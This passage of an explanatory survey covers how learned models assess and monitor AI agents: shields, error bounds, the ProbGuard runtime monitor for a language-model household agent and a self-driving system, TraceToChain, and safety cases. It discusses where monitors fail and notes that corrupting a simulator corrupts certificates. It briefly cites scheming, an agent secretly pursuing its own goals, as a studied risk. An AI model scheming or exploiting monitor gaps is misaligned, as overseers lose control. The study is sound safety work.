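2. It lists the user's concepts that are false at that moment, such as "no skull on the left".
3. It samples nearby states in which the same action works, and removes every concept that is false in one of them.
4. It reports one of the remaining concepts as the missing condition.

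If the list becomes empty, none of the user's concepts explains the failure, so the vocabulary is incomplete. This warning is useful to a safety assessor because PCML's theorems assume that the vocabulary is adequate. However, the program uses the agent's own model to determine whether the plan fails, so a harm that the model leaves out won't appear in the explanation.

When a check fails, the assessor can test the real agent in the same situation. The cleaning robot, for example, can be started with a full battery away from the charger and given two attempts, and this test can be repeated perhaps 50 times. The model predicts 12 or 13 failures. A robot that succeeded 90% of the time would fail 11 or more times in less than 1% of such 50-run tests, so a result near the prediction would be strong evidence of a violation. If the robot does much better than predicted, the assessor has found an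 error in the model and can use the new runs to correct it.

A pass is harder to confirm this way because it doesn't give the assessor a particular situation to try. The assessor can sample starting states, but the same limits of finite testing apply.

### Shields

An assessor can also use the model while the agent is running, by adding a shield, a program that blocks actions the model predicts to be too dangerous. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield can be a table computed in advance for every state and action, whereas each certificate from the explicit world models described earlier covers only one plan.

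Suppose the limit on the risk of stranding the cleaning robot is 1%. At the charger, the risk from cleaning is zero, so the shield allows cleaning. Away from the charger with a full battery, the risk is 75%, so the shield blocks cleaning until the robot has gone to the charger. If the robot can reach the charger reliably, the shield also raises its chance of cleaning the room within two attempts from 75% to 93.75%. This example is unusually favourable, because in most applications making an agent safer reduces its performance.

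The shield also has to consider later steps, because an action that is harmless in itself may lead to a state from which every further action is dangerous. For example, a robot may drive so far that it can't get back to its charger. The calculation for each action therefore assumes that the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. The shield must also permit at least one action in every state the agent can reach, because doing nothing isn't always safe.

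With a pessimistic model, a cautious shield blocks everything the assessor hasn't tested, which may make the agent useless in an unfamiliar home. A shield built on a capability model also can't intervene once a capability is running. It can stop the robot from starting to clean, but not from knocking over a vase while cleaning.

### How small errors grow

These calculations treat the model's probabilities as exact. To see how much an error can matter, let the total variation between two models at one step be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. Suppose it is at most 0.02 everywhere, and the learned model puts the risk of harm over 20 steps at 1%. Each step can add at most 0.02 to the difference, so the real risk could be as high as

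```
0.01 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.41
```

according to this simple bound. A more careful calculation gives a slightly lower limit. If we pair each run of the model with a run of the agent as closely as possible, the two diverge with probability at most 0.02 per step. They are still together after 20 steps with probability at least 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the real risk is at most 0.01 + 0.33 = 34%. An agent can come very close to this limit. If the model gives a 0.05% chance of harm per step and the true chance is 2.05%, the predicted risk over 20 steps is 1% and the true risk is 34%.

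The simple bound keeps the possible error over 20 steps within half a percentage point only if the total variation is at most 0.00025 per step. PCML's 25 runs per query are far too few to reach that precision. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.25, an estimate from 25 runs has a standard error of about 0.09, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 470 runs.

The variational distance that Bramblett and colleagues report is an average over transitions, so it can't replace total variation in this formula. For the earlier cleaning model with wrong probabilities, the variational distance is 0.10 but the total variation is 0.15. An average over many states can also be low while the model is badly wrong about one of them.

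Errors usually do less damage than the bound allows, since some overstate the risk. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that an optimiser tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose ten plans each have a 5% risk of harm, and an assessor tests each plan 25 times. The chance that at least one plan shows no harm is about 96%, and a planner looking for the safest plan will choose such a plan. The assessor can correct for this by testing the chosen plan again and ignoring the earlier runs.

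Small errors in a model's probabilities matter most when an agent stays in the same state for a long time. In Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' models of a self-driving car, the chance of staying in the same abstract state from one step to the next is above 99.9%. If the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.00001 per step but the true probability is 0.00002, for example, the risk over 10,000 steps (less than 17 minutes of driving at ten steps per second) is about 18% instead of 10%.

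### Checks on language-model agents

The most thorough way to check a language-model agent is to ask for its action in every state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that does this when a person has already written a model of the environment. The tool describes each state to the language model and reads an action from its reply. With one action for each state, the environment and the agent together form a Markov chain, and a model checker can check whether the chain meets the specification.

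This method covers states that random tests would rarely reach, but it requires the agent's choice to depend only on the current state, and most language-model agents also act on earlier parts of the conversation. The tasks are also small, and the language models still did worse on them than ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues instead learn the chain from recorded runs. The transition probabilities in their system, ProbGuard, reflect both what the agent chooses and what happens as a result, because ProbGuard doesn't model the environment separately. One of its specifications is that a household agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. The chain therefore needs to track only whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded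 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, so the estimated probability of that transition is about 17%.

ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible. If a state has four possible transitions and one of them never occurs in 25 attempts, that transition's estimated probability is 1/29, or 3.4%, instead of zero. This partly addresses the problem of a fall that never occurs in the data, provided the designers included falling among the possible transitions.

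Before each step, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning lists the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely. The agent then decides how to proceed.

The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent, and learned each chain from 30 recorded runs per task. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

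| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% | | |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by about the same percentage. ProbGuard does better at every threshold, but when it stops the agent at a threshold of 0.9, the advantage is small. At 0.5, it preserves most completed tasks but misses more than half of unsafe runs. Warning the agent instead works much better, perhaps because a falsely warned agent can still finish its task. However, one run in seven is still unsafe, which would be unacceptable in a real kitchen.

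ProbGuard also monitored the self-driving system Apollo in a simulator. Apollo combines neural networks with handwritten logic and contains no language model, so this tests the method on a different type of agent. ProbGuard issued a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The researchers measured false alarms separately, on safe runs from six scenarios.

| Threshold | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe runs |
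|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The threshold that gave the longest warnings also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the threshold without false alarms, three of the seven average warnings were shorter than a second. ProbGuard's own calculation takes about a tenth of a second in this domain, so a warning of a hundredth of a second would arrive too late. The perfect detection rate overstates how useful the warnings are, because an operator also needs time to react.

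Both experiments test monitoring during a run, and the researchers don't claim that 30 runs can certify a model before deployment. Estimating the probability of a violation to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task, and an impractical number for driving. A weaker guarantee needs only 185 to 1,016 runs, but it makes no allowance for unseen transitions. Even the stronger guarantee, with its ten-point margin, is too loose for a specification that permits a 1% risk. Both guarantees also assume that the chain's states contain everything relevant about the past, and a household agent's memory could easily violate that assumption.

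*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests that assumption. Its program, TraceToChain, sorts the steps of recorded runs into a few states and adds two end states, success and failure. It checks whether the current and previous states together predict the next state better than the current state alone. If they do, the program reports that the runs don't support the simple chain. It also compares the predicted time to success with the observed time.

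An assessor can use a chain that passes to predict how an agent would do with more time, without running the agent again. For example, if at each step an agent succeeds with probability 0.08, fails for good with probability 0.02, and otherwise continues, it will succeed within 10 steps 52% of the time and within 20 steps 70% of the time.

The researchers fitted chains to half of the runs from each of seven controlled test systems and compared their predictions with the other half. Across all step counts, the largest error in the predicted success rate was 5.3 percentage points for the worst system and 4.8 for the median one. These predictions are accurate enough to plan a step budget but not to enforce a 1% limit. The experiment measured only whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they did harm along the way. The researchers left tests on recorded runs from SWE-bench, a software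 repair benchmark, and from a customer-service benchmark for future work.

*ATLAS* shows how easily someone could mistake a learned chain for a guarantee. In one test scenario, every path observed in 20 runs eventually led to success, which the paper presents as a pattern in the recorded behaviour. A model checker given the resulting chain would calculate a success rate of 100%, but an agent that failed 5% of the time would still have a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

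### Whether people predict the agent better

A person who signs off on a robot also needs to understand the model well enough to question it. Verma and colleagues tested part of this in a user study for their capability discovery program. They recruited 108 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and explained the rules of the game with Link and Ganon. One group read descriptions of the five keystrokes, while the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities, written in plain English sentences generated from the symbolic rules. To encourage careful reading, they had everyone match each description with a short summary.

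Both groups then answered the same five questions. Each question showed a picture of the game at the start and another at the end, and participants chose which of five sequences would take the agent from the first to the second. The sequences were made up of keystrokes for one group and capabilities for the other. After quality screening, the analysis included 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group.

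The capability group answered all five questions faster, and the differences were statistically significant. They also gave more correct answers, but the researchers report no significance test for accuracy. Part of the speed advantage may come from shorter sequences, since "defeat Ganon, then pick up the key" is quicker to read than a long list of keystrokes.

The study supports the claim that capabilities are a convenient level of description. It is weaker evidence for safety, because participants answered questions about how the agent could reach a given result and did not have to predict when it would fail or what else it might do. The game was also deterministic, so participants never saw rules with several possible outcomes. In a closer test, participants would read the rules, see a charged robot away from its charger, and estimate how often it will end up stranded. Researchers would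 then compare these estimates with real runs. A control group could watch recordings of the same robot instead of reading the rules.

### What assessors now ask for

Developers often justify the release of an AI system with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) warns that a safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. Developers are under pressure to release quickly, and AI-generated documents can look coherent without any human understanding behind them.

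One proposal is that the person who makes the decision should document their own understanding of the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. Tests would check whether this person can explain the material, reason with it, make predictions, challenge it, and revise their view. The person would also list what they don't understand and explain whether it matters.

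A capability model could supply some of these tests. An examiner could ask a decision-maker why the cleaning robot passes when it starts at the charger but fails when it starts elsewhere, then ask them to predict the effect of a larger battery. Running the robot would show whether the prediction was right.

Barrett and colleagues also require evidence that every simplification in the argument is "true enough" for the decision. This requirement suits learned models because how much error is acceptable depends on how the model is used. A model with a total variation error of 0.02 per step may be adequate for comparing two cleaning robots, but it can't support a 1% limit on harm over 20 steps.

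They tried their method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, that was deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work beside people. The risk they examined was scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues goals of its own. Working through the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that the tests can distinguish understanding from memorization. They found that customers like RobotCorp would benefit if developers provided safety cases for their general-purpose models, which developers don't currently do. A customer with a suitable simulator could still use PCML to learn a capability model without the developer's cooperation.

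The simulator then needs its own validation. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a July 2026 update to a set of principles for AI oversight, argues that rules about what AI systems generate and what they may do are not enough, because an error in a learned environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. Whoever deploys a system that depends on such an environment should therefore first establish that the environment is valid for the intended use.

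The principles call for real-world tests before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation, and for safe behaviour in conditions that the simulation omitted. For PCML, this would mean comparing some of the simulated attempts with attempts in real homes. If the simulator contains no stairs, querying it will not produce a rule about falling down them, however many queries are run. Operators should keep time-stamped records of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. They should also protect the learned environment against tampering, because an attacker who corrupts a simulator can corrupt the certificates that depend on it.

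Stanford Law School considers the science too immature for rigid requirements, so its principles include questions instead of numerical standards. The questions include where the environment stops being reliable, whether anyone has independently tested how well results transfer to the real world, and who can stop a deployment if the evidence is inadequate. The principles cover models of the environment, but not models of an agent's capabilities or policy.

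None of this work shows institutional use. The experiments with ProbGuard, TraceToChain and capability descriptions were research exercises, and none was used to decide whether to release an agent. The release decision in Barrett and colleagues' trial was fictional, and Stanford Law School's principles don't describe a case in which a regulator, auditor or laboratory relied on a learned symbolic model.
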